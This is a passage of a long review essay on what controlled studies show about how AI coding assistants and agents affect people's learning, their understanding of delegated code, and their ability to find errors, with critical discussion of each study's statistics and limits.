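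The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz about the library, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in a hundred trials (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Everyone with AI finished both tasks, but the group without it scored higher on the quiz even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task.

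The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading it. This comparison is tentative because Shen and Tamkin had not planned it in advance, and the 14 questions were split among three types. A plausible reason for the difference is that people without AI got more practice working through errors. In this style of programming, calling a function often doesn't run it until the programmer writes "await" in front. Someone who forgets gets a warning that the operation was never awaited, and has to find out what that means before going on. The group without AI ran into many more errors of this kind, and the quiz asked about the same concepts. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had AI.

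### What "17% lower" means

InfoQ (2026), a news site for programmers, reported that developers with AI scored 17% lower. So did Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works and where Shen was a research fellow. But Anthropic gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, which is a gap of 17 percentage points and a relative drop of about 25%, not 17%.

The paper's own figures are also slightly inconsistent. It describes 4.15 points out of 27 as a 17% difference, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. Anthropic's chart shows the group without AI at about 65% rather than 67%, which would fit a gap of 15 percentage points. That is probably the safer figure.

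The effect size depends less on this confusion. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.738 means that about 77% of the people without AI scored above the AI group's average. But with 26 people in each group, a rough calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot study, with 20 people, found a *d* of 1.7. They expected a pilot to exaggerate the effect, so they planned the main trial around half that figure, and the result was even lower.

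Of the 52 participants, 29 reported at least seven years of coding and only four reported three years or less, though InfoQ calls them "52 junior engineers" and Anthropic calls them mostly junior. They were new to Trio, but 38 had already used asyncio, Python's standard library for similar work. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, although four people are too few to say much about the least experienced. The trial is therefore good evidence about working programmers who meet an unfamiliar tool, but much weaker evidence about students learning to program.

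The participants also had little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as possible and paid everyone $150 regardless of their score. The participants knew a quiz was coming, but several people in the AI group said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention, and one admitted to getting "lazy". Someone who needed Trio for next month's project might take more care, though plenty of programmers also work to deadlines.

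The finding that AI saved no significant time may not last. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke says that about half of the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, and that the other AI users were 25% faster. Those who retyped code scored no better than those who pasted it, and people who use an agent don't have to do either.

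Goedecke also points out that learning less from each task need not mean learning less overall. If a programmer learns three quarters as much per task with AI, roughly the ratio of the two groups' quiz scores, they would have to finish a third more tasks to learn as much in a year. A 25% cut in the time per task would be just enough. However, the ratio probably overstates how much the AI group learned relative to the other group, since people who already knew asyncio could answer some questions without learning anything from the tasks. Programmers also learn less from a second task with the same library than from the first. Goedecke suspects that there is no real substitute for working through code by hand.

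### Six ways of using the assistant

Some people learned a lot with AI. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, based on what people asked, how often they asked and how much code they wrote themselves.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
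| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

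The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group that never had AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The data can't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations, and Anthropic says it draws no causal link from the analysis.

How people used the AI may reflect what they already knew. A programmer who understands asynchronous code needs to ask only about an unfamiliar term, and would also have done well on the quiz without AI. Prior confusion may likewise explain the lowest scores. People who asked the AI for a larger share of debugging help tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.41), but someone who is already lost has more need to paste in errors and ask for a fix.

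Comparing the better half of the AI users with everyone who worked by hand is also unfair. Suppose half of each group are strong programmers, who would score 80% after working by hand, and half are weaker ones, who would score 50%. The group without AI then averages 65%. If using AI lowers everyone's score by 15 points, the strong programmers who used it also score 65%, so they look unharmed even though they lost 15 points.

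Scores in the trial also varied by roughly 20 percentage points from person to person, so the average of two people could easily be 15 points off. The 86% may only reflect two good programmers who happened to work the same way. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between the top 12 and the bottom 12.

### Two days later

Unlike Shen and Tamkin's study, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) included a delayed test. The analysis covered 55 computer science students, nearly all with less than a year of experience in C, who had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs. One group had ChatGPT-4.5, and the other had Google with its AI features switched off. Both groups then answered ten open questions without their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

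The ChatGPT group wrote better programs than the comparison group, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less. Its memory scores were 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. These memory gaps were 0.71 and 0.77 standard deviations, close to what Shen and Tamkin found. The two groups forgot at about the same rate, which suggests that the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with.

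Forty-eight hours is a short delay, and the first quiz may have slowed forgetting in both groups, because recalling something helps people remember it. The questions also mixed programming concepts with details of the student's own solution. When asked two days later for a line of the code they had submitted, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall any, compared with one of the 26 others. Part of the gap therefore comes from not remembering one program rather than from a weaker grasp of C. The ChatGPT users had also spent about 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the other group, and people usually remember less of what they spend less time on.

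*It's Complicated* (2026) describes an earlier study of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, in which those given an AI code generator wrote better code in practice. Their overall scores without it did not differ significantly from the other group's, either immediately or a week later. With so few learners, the study could have missed a moderate loss, but the result suggests that AI help doesn't always reduce learning. In school mathematics, by contrast, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam.

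### Consultants doing a data scientist's job

The programming studies looked at people doing their own kind of work, but in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave people work from someone else's job. They assigned consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), most of whom said they couldn't code, two of three 90-minute data science tasks (coding, statistics and prediction). About half, chosen at random, got ChatGPT and a 20-minute training session in using it. The others got a 20-minute session on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. According to BCG (2024), the tool was the business version of ChatGPT, with GPT-4 and a data analysis feature, and 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI to set a benchmark.

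Wiles and colleagues chose problems that ChatGPT could explain well but not solve alone. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. ChatGPT users who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics. Everyone then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the study found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which lets its wearer lift more only while they have it on.

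In Shen and Tamkin's study, AI users knew less than people who had worked by hand, but in this trial the consultants with ChatGPT knew about as much as those without it. Possibly neither group learned much, since three hours is a short time to pick up data science. The trial shows that someone who does a job well with AI can end up no better at it than a person who did it badly, but it doesn't show that using ChatGPT made the consultants learn less.

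Afterwards, the ChatGPT users were also less accurate than the others at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, and they overestimated its abilities. This casts doubt on the idea that people will learn to supervise AI simply by using it. However, only 487 of the 986 consultants who took part submitted work on the tasks, so the comparison is fair only if similar people dropped out of both groups.

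### Law students who did better afterwards

For *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), Daniel Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota preregistered a prediction that using AI would cause a learning loss. According to the abstract reprinted in Centennial Man's *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), about 100 second- and third-year law students worked through four linked tasks. A randomly chosen half used AI for the first task, nobody used it for the second and third, and everybody used it for the last.

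Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who had commented on a draft, gives the details. The students played junior lawyers whose boss wanted a summary of an unfamiliar rule about conditions that are attached to objects and bind their later owners. They had 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo, and the AI group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources. After that, they had an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation, and 20 minutes to improve it with Gemini.

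The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The AI group did no worse on the closed-book questions and wrote better second memos, although nobody had AI for those. Schwarcz said in an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage on the second memos disappears once the analysis accounts for the quality of each student's first memo. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped students understand the rule and that this understanding carried over.

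The students still had their first memos while they wrote the second, so a simpler explanation is that those whose memos Gemini had improved were working from better notes, without necessarily understanding more than the others. Controlling for first-memo quality can't separate the two explanations, because the better memo makes the difference in both. The closed-book questions are a fairer test of what the students knew. On those, the abstract reports no harm from AI but doesn't report a benefit either, and six questions are too few to detect small differences.

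A reader of the Leiter Reports post *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) also objected that 75 minutes was too short for the students without AI to absorb the material. A co-author of the study replied that the sources ran to 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words. Students without AI used about 69 minutes on average, and students with AI used about 61. The co-author conceded that nobody knows how much of that time they spent reading. If the students without AI were rushing, AI may have made up for a lack of time that practicing lawyers might not face, though they often work in a hurry too.

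In the last task, students with weak memos improved them with Gemini, while students with strong memos tended to make theirs worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left let the AI make their carefully chosen wording less precise. Some of this could happen without AI, because a memo that gets an unusually high mark once will, on average, get a lower one the next time. Every student had Gemini at this stage, so there was no group without it for comparison.

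### Why the results differ

The memos may explain why the law students gained, but they don't explain why the students did as well on the closed-book questions as people who had read everything unaided. The programmers with AI, by contrast, did clearly worse on their quiz.

One likely reason is that the law students asked the AI for a summary of the rule they needed to know next, so reading the answer was a form of studying. The programmers could ask for working code for a timer, paste it in and still learn almost nothing about how Trio runs several functions at once. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who asked for explanations did learn more, which fits this account, although they may have been better programmers anyway.

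The instructions also differed. Schwarcz and colleagues told students to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask about anything unclear. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to hurry. The law students with AI spent an hour on the material, only about eight minutes less than those without it, whereas Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users cut their time by a third. Time alone can't fully explain the differences in learning, however, because Shen and Tamkin's AI group worked almost as long as the group without AI and still learned less. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

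Prior training probably matters too. By the second year, law students have had a lot of practice at reading cases and testing rules against examples, so they were equipped to judge Gemini's summary. Most of the consultants had no such background in data science. Schwarcz still bans AI for first-year students, arguing that they need to build these skills first and that nobody has data on the long-term effects. But experience didn't protect Shen and Tamkin's programmers, most of whom had been coding for seven years or more. Experience may help only when the new material is similar enough to the old for a person to spot what they haven't understood.

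None of the trials varied these factors one at a time. The trials also used different AI models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than GPT-4o.

### With an agent instead of a chat window

Shen and Tamkin call their result a lower bound because an agent requires even less from its user than a chat assistant does. To get help from a chat assistant, a programmer has to decide what to ask, and some participants reread the instructions and rewrote their questions several times before sending them. An agent can start from the task description. The participants who delegated the work to the chat assistant, which is the closest case to using an agent, scored 39%. The argument is reasonable, but Shen and Tamkin didn't test an agent, and a current agent can also explain its code far better than GPT-4o could.

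Nobody seems to have repeated the trial using an agent, with a comparison group working by hand and a quiz weeks later. Balepur and colleagues came closest, but they compared their agent with a chatbot rather than with no AI. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers spent up to two and a quarter hours adding a feature to an unfamiliar program for tracking golf competitions. All used GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than the ones in the trials above. The study had only ten participants and no group working without the agent, so it can't show whether they would have learned more by hand.

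An agent would probably finish both Trio tasks in a few minutes, leaving the programmer with working code and no particular reason to learn how Trio works. A quiz on the library would then mostly measure whether they had read the code. Both of these agent studies instead examine how well people understand the particular program they ended up with, which is closer to the shop programmer's problem.

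## How well do people understand work that an AI agent did for them?

The most direct evidence comes from Balepur and colleagues, who gave 54 students 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either an agent or a chatbot. In the game, two players take turns placing two symbols each on a five-by-five board until one of them fills a row or column. The agent was Aider, an open-source program running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. It summarized its changes and let students accept or reject each one. The chatbot ran the same model but couldn't see the students' code. The instructions didn't mention that students would be asked about the code afterward.

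The agent users finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements, but they understood their own programs less well. They answered about 67% of 12 questions about those programs correctly, compared with about 84% for the chatbot users, a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations. The size of the gap varied widely across the four kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's d |
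|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that appear in their program | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Tell their own snippet from an equivalent one | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a piece of their code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict what would happen if a detail changed | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

About half of the overall gap comes from the questions on recognizing snippets, where the agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Students who typed the code themselves have an advantage on these questions, so the questions about purpose are better evidence of a missing mental model. In one purpose question, students saw the function that draws the board and chose among four descriptions of what it does. The agent users got more than a third of the purpose questions wrong, although they could see the code and had submitted it as their own.

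The agent users did as well as the others only on the prediction questions, which come closest to what the programmer at the online shop needed. For example, participants had to predict what would happen if the status line on the page got a new identifier while the rest of the program still looked for the old one (the line would never update). Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that the agent users understood how the website behaved but not its code. The first explanation doesn't fit very well, since both groups got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

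A teacher or manager who looked only at the agent users' programs would have had trouble telling the strong students from the weak ones. Nearly all of their games scored well, regardless of how the students had done on a web programming quiz at the start. Among the chatbot users, students who had done better on the quiz also wrote better games. In both groups, the quiz predicted how well students understood their programs.

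### Extending the game without the agent

Everyone had the restricted chatbot during the 20-minute extension task, so the work wasn't fully unassisted. The agent users had five minutes to practise with it, while the others had used it for the whole first task.

The agent users did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. After adjusting for the starting quiz, their advantage is 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% range from 16 points worse to 24 points better. The experiment is too small to show whether having used an agent helps or hurts with the next change.

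Balepur and colleagues argue that this small 3.8-point advantage combines two opposite effects. In their model, the agent raised students' scores on the first task, and students with better first programs did better on the extension, which adds 17.7 points. The agent also lowered comprehension, and students who understood less did worse on the extension, which subtracts 20.4 points. Another 6.5 points come from neither effect.

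This is the basis for the claim that the agent users' advantage reverses once first-task accuracy is held constant. That comparison is biased because the agent changed first-task accuracy. The proposed effect through comprehension has a similar weakness. Comprehension wasn't randomly assigned, and a general skill that the 12-question quiz missed could improve both students' comprehension of their code and their performance on the extension.

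The scoring also favoured students who started with a working program. A game that can't place symbols automatically loses three of the 12 marks on the extension, and one that can't detect a win loses another three. The agent users may well have understood less but started with better programs, though the experiment directly shows only that the two groups did about equally well.

### How the students prompted and reviewed

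Of the 27 agent users, 25 pasted in the task's requirements nearly word for word at least once, and such prompts made up 79% of the total. These students averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. The nine who translated a requirement into specific code elements, for example by naming the tag and variable they wanted, averaged 74%, although the two groups had similar scores on the starting quiz. The groups overlap because some students did both.

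The six students who asked the agent to explain the project had the lowest average, at 64%, whereas people who asked for explanations did best in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Balepur and colleagues' example of such a prompt, "First, explain the whole project", suggests that at least some of these students were asking about the starter files, not code the agent had written for them.

Seven students accepted the agent's changes one file at a time and averaged 78% on comprehension, while six accepted changes by sending the next prompt and averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had also done better on the starting quiz (71% against 60%), but careful review was still associated with better comprehension after adjusting for this. Even the careful reviewers scored below the average chatbot user.

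Balepur and colleagues conclude that reviewing, in its current form, may never replace writing as a way to understand code. Seven students are too few to support a conclusion that strong, especially since these students had little reason to review carefully. They could see in the preview that the game worked, and they didn't expect anyone to ask about the code. They also had more code to take in, with main program files averaging 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users. Among the agent users, those with shorter files and fewer comments understood their programs better, although some students said the comments made the code easier to extend.

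The agent users knew that they understood less than the chatbot users. They rated their own understanding lower, and across both groups these ratings matched the test scores fairly well. All 33 people Oertel and colleagues interviewed also said they generally understand generated code less well than code they write themselves.

They preferred the agent anyway. The chatbot users, too, rated an agent higher for future tasks, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 2.7 for the chatbot, but they gave their highest rating, 4.1, to being able to switch between the two. One student wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Another rarely reviewed the changes despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run. A third asked, "What's the point of learning all this" if AI can do the building, which is a reasonable question about a game that nobody will maintain.

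### Compared with no AI at all

That experiment had no group that worked without AI. The students sent their agent about six prompts each, whereas an agent from late 2026 would probably build the whole game from one pasted description.

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues compared programming with and without AI. The 69 participants were 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one task with any AI tools they liked, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and another with none, and had up to 75 minutes for each. After each task, a language model wrote questions about the person's code, which the person answered in writing. Half of the participants had AI on the first task and half on the second, so the effects of practice and tiredness should roughly cancel out. Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 90 people but excluded 21, including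 any who broke the instructions.

People got a median of 87.5% of the questions right for code they had written with AI, compared with 100% for code they had written without it. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.58, which would lower a 90% chance of answering correctly to about 84%. Balepur and colleagues found a larger loss. People who chose their own tools may have done more of the work themselves, but the two experiments also used different questions and comparison groups.

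In return, people completed much more of the work. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership gives the median completeness as 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without. The tradeoff was largest when participants had to write a set of automated tests from scratch. Completeness rose from 42.5 to 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 67%, though only 12 master's students did this task. Among the professionals and researchers alone, there was also a loss, but it was not statistically significant, and 22 people are too few to show whether experience protects against it.

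The type of question also mattered here. The loss was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why the person had implemented something in a certain way, and not for questions about where the code did something. That makes sense, because someone who accepts a design without choosing it has no reasons to give. A person can find where the code does something by reading it, but the reason for a choice may not be written down anywhere.

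### Changing code that someone else wrote

Professional programmers mostly change large programs that already exist, and two small experiments on such programs found no clear loss of understanding.

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab et al., 2025), 15 graduate students added features to a sports website of about 3,800 lines. They had 30 minutes without AI and then 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code and answered questions in a chat. With Copilot, they finished the first step in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. After each half hour, they answered eight questions about the website's code. They scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

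With only 15 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate loss of understanding. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the website when they started using Copilot. That should have raised their scores with Copilot and may have hidden some harm, though they were probably also more tired by then.

One student pasted in the first solution that Copilot offered and passed all 13 tests, but scored only 5 out of 15 on the questions. The eight students who scored highest with Copilot went back from writing code to looking it over about 11 times each, compared with about twice each for the other seven. Qiao and colleagues point out that stronger programmers may simply be more likely to check.

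In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (2026), Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues gave 21 students two programming tasks on an online shop with almost 250 files. For the first, adding user registration, 11 students could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o and ten could use only ordinary web resources. For the second, adding a login, nobody had outside help. After each task, the students sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered questions about the details. Average comprehension was 0.59 out of 1 in the AI group and 0.62 in the other. Six of the 11 students with AI finished the registration task, compared with four of the ten without it. Only one student from the AI group and two from the other finished the login.

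Alakmeh and colleagues argue that these averages hide large differences between students, so they sorted them into three types. The three "self-sufficient" students needed no AI and averaged 0.73 on comprehension. The ten "understanding-gated" students worked out how the system fitted together and planned the change themselves, but struggled to carry it out without AI; they averaged 0.76. The eight "AI-steered" students also relied on AI for the plan and averaged 0.36. Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT for the registration task finished it, but none of the eight finished the login task.

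The sorting makes this contrast look stronger than it is. Alakmeh and colleagues used the students' sketches and test answers to sort them into types, so it isn't surprising that the types differ in comprehension. Three of the AI-steered students were in the group that never had AI during the study. The label may largely reflect weak preparation for this kind of programming, which would lead to both low comprehension and heavy reliance on AI.

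Who wrote the code may explain why these two experiments did not find the loss that others did. Balepur and colleagues asked people about programs that one group had written by hand and the other had not. On an existing website, neither group wrote most of the code, and half an hour of working by hand may not teach people much about it. Qiao and colleagues' students got only about half of the questions right even without Copilot.

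*Beyond the Prompt* used an agent on existing code, which neither experiment did. The ten developers worked on the golf program, which has about 67,000 lines, and then explained what they had done and how their solution worked. One developer passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored zero for understanding, remarking, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but explained the solution well.

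Four others did well on both counts, though they had the code open for only 1.5% of the session. They spent about a quarter of the time watching the agent work and often checked the running application. Developers may therefore be able to follow an agent's work without reading much code. However, six of the 14 points for understanding were for explaining well how they had approached the task, not how the code worked.

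### Understanding that a team shares

Teams can also lose their understanding of a program. In an entrepreneurship course Storey taught, student teams built software over a semester, and by the seventh or eighth week one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey looked into it with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The code may have been messy too, and Storey doesn't say how much of it AI had written, so the story isn't evidence that AI causes teams to lose this understanding.

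Storey, in *Cognitive debt*, treats the debt as a property of a project, unlike cognitive load, which is the strain a person feels at a given moment. In a large project nobody knows everything, and the team manages as long as somebody understands each part. A moderate loss of understanding in each person can therefore become a large loss for the team. If one person writes each part of a program, another reviews it, and each has a 90% chance of being able to explain that part later, then about 1% of the parts have nobody who can explain them (0.1 × 0.1). If delegation lowers each person's chance to 60%, the figure rises to 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The real figure would probably be higher, because the author and the reviewer are likely to skim the same difficult parts.

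Some programmers have objected that this loss of understanding is just the result of poor engineering. Storey names Michael Würsch among those who argue that clear specifications, careful reviews, thorough testing and documented designs should prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI makes it so easy to add to a program that the code can grow faster than even a disciplined team's shared understanding. On this view, AI speeds up an old problem. Whether it does so in practice depends on how much of the saved time teams spend on reviewing and documenting, and nobody seems to have measured that.

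Storey also agrees with the software author Martin Fowler that a team must eventually repay cognitive debt, as it must repay technical debt. An agent can make part of this easier by describing what the code does, but it can't recover reasons that nobody recorded. Storey calls this gap intent debt, and it makes later changes to the program harder for both people and agents.

The evidence on teams is limited. Storey lists warning signs of cognitive debt, such as people hesitating to change the code or depending on one or two colleagues who still understand it, but leaves open how to measure the debt itself. Ahmad's *Comprehension Debt In Genai-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* is a qualitative study of undergraduate software projects, so it can show how gaps in understanding arise but not how large they are. Comprehension debt means much the same as cognitive debt, and *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou,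 Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as versions of one problem.

Qiao and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of projects that adopted an AI coding tool. The projects sped up only for the first two months, but their code stayed more complex. The slowdown could mean that teams were losing track of their programs, but ordinary technical debt from the more complex code would explain it just as well. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to question the teams. They could ask every member of a team about changes from a few weeks earlier, count the parts that nobody can explain, and compare the result with teams that write more of their code by hand.

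There also seems to be no study of how well professionals understand their own systems after an agent has worked on them. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, gave 24 developers either Copilot's agent or its question-and-answer mode for tasks on existing code. The agent cut the average time by about 62% but didn't make the code significantly more correct, and developers moved from working with the tool to passively supervising it. Appelt and Glauben raise concerns about skill erosion, but they measured time, workload and behaviour, not what the developers understood.

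People who maintain a system already have a mental model of it, but the participants in these experiments all started without one. Each change that maintainers don't follow would leave their model slightly more out of date. They might not notice until one of their predictions about the system failed, perhaps months later, so an experiment that lasts one afternoon can't detect this.

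## Can people still find errors in work they delegated?

Oertel and colleagues asked 35 participants to find planted errors in a Java method they had written by hand, one they had written with a chat model, and one they had never seen. Participants did best on the code they had written by hand.

| Code | Errors found | Average search time | Estimated seconds per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 |
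| Written with the chat model | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 |

The last column comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. The plain averages are higher (37, 60 and 109 seconds), partly because of a few very slow searches. People clearly found errors faster in code they had written with AI than in unseen code. The gap between AI-assisted and handwritten code is less certain (p = 0.043). People took an estimated 22% less time per error in code they had written by hand than in code they had written with AI, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 38%.

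The tasks were small: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. The chat model was Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, with its reasoning mode switched off. Given only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt all ten times. Every solution had to pass the researchers' tests before the experimenter planted four errors in each person's own methods and five in the unseen one. People then had to find the errors by reading, without AI or other tools.

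Programming took 24 minutes 41 seconds by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chat model, and the later search for errors took only 30 seconds longer in the AI-assisted code. But out of four errors, people missed an average of 0.8 in the AI-assisted code and 0.46 in the handwritten code, or about one extra missed error for every three programs. The net saving of 9 minutes 40 seconds would therefore disappear if each extra missed error took about 28 minutes to deal with later. If each program had one error instead of four, that figure would rise to nearly two hours. A wrong grade that a teacher spots at once can be fixed in much less time, but the online shop's wrong totals might take longer to deal with.

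This trade-off may not hold for a large system. The participants knew the method contained errors and could read all of it. The shop's programmer first has to work out which of many files to read, which requires a mental model of how the parts fit together. An agent can write those files in minutes, but the time a person needs to read them grows with their number. Three participants saw little or no difference on tasks this small but expected one to grow with the size of the task. Nine said they usually understand generated code poorly and that it feels more like unknown code. If that happens in a large program, the results for the unseen method may be a better guide. Participants took twice as long to find each error in that method as in the AI-assisted code.

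The gap could widen or narrow over several weeks. People will forget the lines they wrote by hand, but they may remember their design decisions for longer. Oertel and colleagues tested everyone in a single session, so their data can't show how the gap changes.

A programmer's ability mattered at least as much as who had written the code. Each extra point of self-rated coding skill on a five-point scale was associated with 37% less time per error. Among the AI-assisted programs, people took longer when more of the final code came from the model and when they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Oertel and colleagues hadn't planned this last analysis, and weaker programmers may have copied more because they needed to.

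### Why finding faults might suffer most

Writing a program by hand gives people practice at working through errors and teaches them where that program tends to break, which they miss when they accept working code. Finding a fault from the code alone is also harder than many other tasks. A person can often tell what a line does by reading it, but to find a fault they have to know what the program should do, notice where it does something else and guess at a cause.

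Researchers have tested only parts of this explanation. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers with AI encountered fewer errors than those without it, and their quiz scores were furthest behind on questions about finding errors. Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' study said that their own mistakes had helped them look for errors. One said they had "already made the mistakes, and then you knew what to look out for."

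These findings fit the explanation, but neither study varied the number of errors people encountered while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would give everyone an AI assistant and put errors in its code for half of them to fix. If the explanation is right, that half should later be better at debugging. The test would also have to measure other skills to show that debugging suffers most. Oertel and colleagues measured only the search for errors.

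Correcting an AI's mistakes could in principle give people practice at finding errors, but some people hand the mistakes back to the AI. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants described pasting in an error message, getting new code, and pasting in the next error message, without getting a working program or a better grasp of the problem. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, describes two who got stuck and then relied on the AI even more instead of repairing their understanding. Another student found it hard to tell whether the AI was on the right track once it "started changing a ton of things at once." These are personal accounts, so they don't show how common the habit is.

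Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study also did not use the ten minutes they had saved to test the code more thoroughly. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they checked the two programs, and ten of them admitted to checking the generated code only superficially.

### When nobody says there is an error

Outside experiments, people usually aren't told when an AI's answer contains a mistake. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people notice anyway, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

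In the first of three experiments, 359 people did the puzzles in a laboratory, and about two thirds of them could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with AI got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers four times out of five. They were also more confident than the people without AI (77% against 65%), even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

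Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning.

People followed the AI's wrong answers about four times in five, but that rate makes the effect look larger than it is. The wrong answers were ones people tend to give on their own, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the AI would have made a mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Because people consulted the AI on only about half of the puzzles, that is roughly one extra mistake for every four wrong answers they received. Participants also had no particular reason to suspect that the AI was rigged, so trusting it was fairly reasonable.

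In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but didn't noticeably change how often they followed wrong answers. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people without these incentives. But the incentives also made people better at solving puzzles on their own, and their accuracy fell more when the AI was wrong (from 64.2% without AI to 45.5%, compared with 42.4% to 30.7% for the others). *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people become less willing to admit they don't know even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

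Shaw and Nave's experiments show that people who could have found some of these mistakes themselves often didn't try. The experiments can't show that people lost any ability to solve puzzles, because nobody took a later test without AI. Checking the answer to a short puzzle is also much easier than checking a program.

People may check an AI's work even less when the AI is more accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes an earlier experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international test of adults, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others got recommendations from a program that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 85% program spent less time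 and effort on each application than those with the 75% program, and judged the applicants less accurately.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a mathematical model in which people save effort when they can. Suppose a recruiter can always get the right answer by studying an application, but finds this worth the effort only if the program has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the program's answer is 75% likely to be right, the recruiter studies the application and gets it right. If the answer is 85% likely to be right, the recruiter accepts it and is wrong 15% of the time. A better program can therefore lead to worse decisions, until it becomes so good that few mistakes remain.

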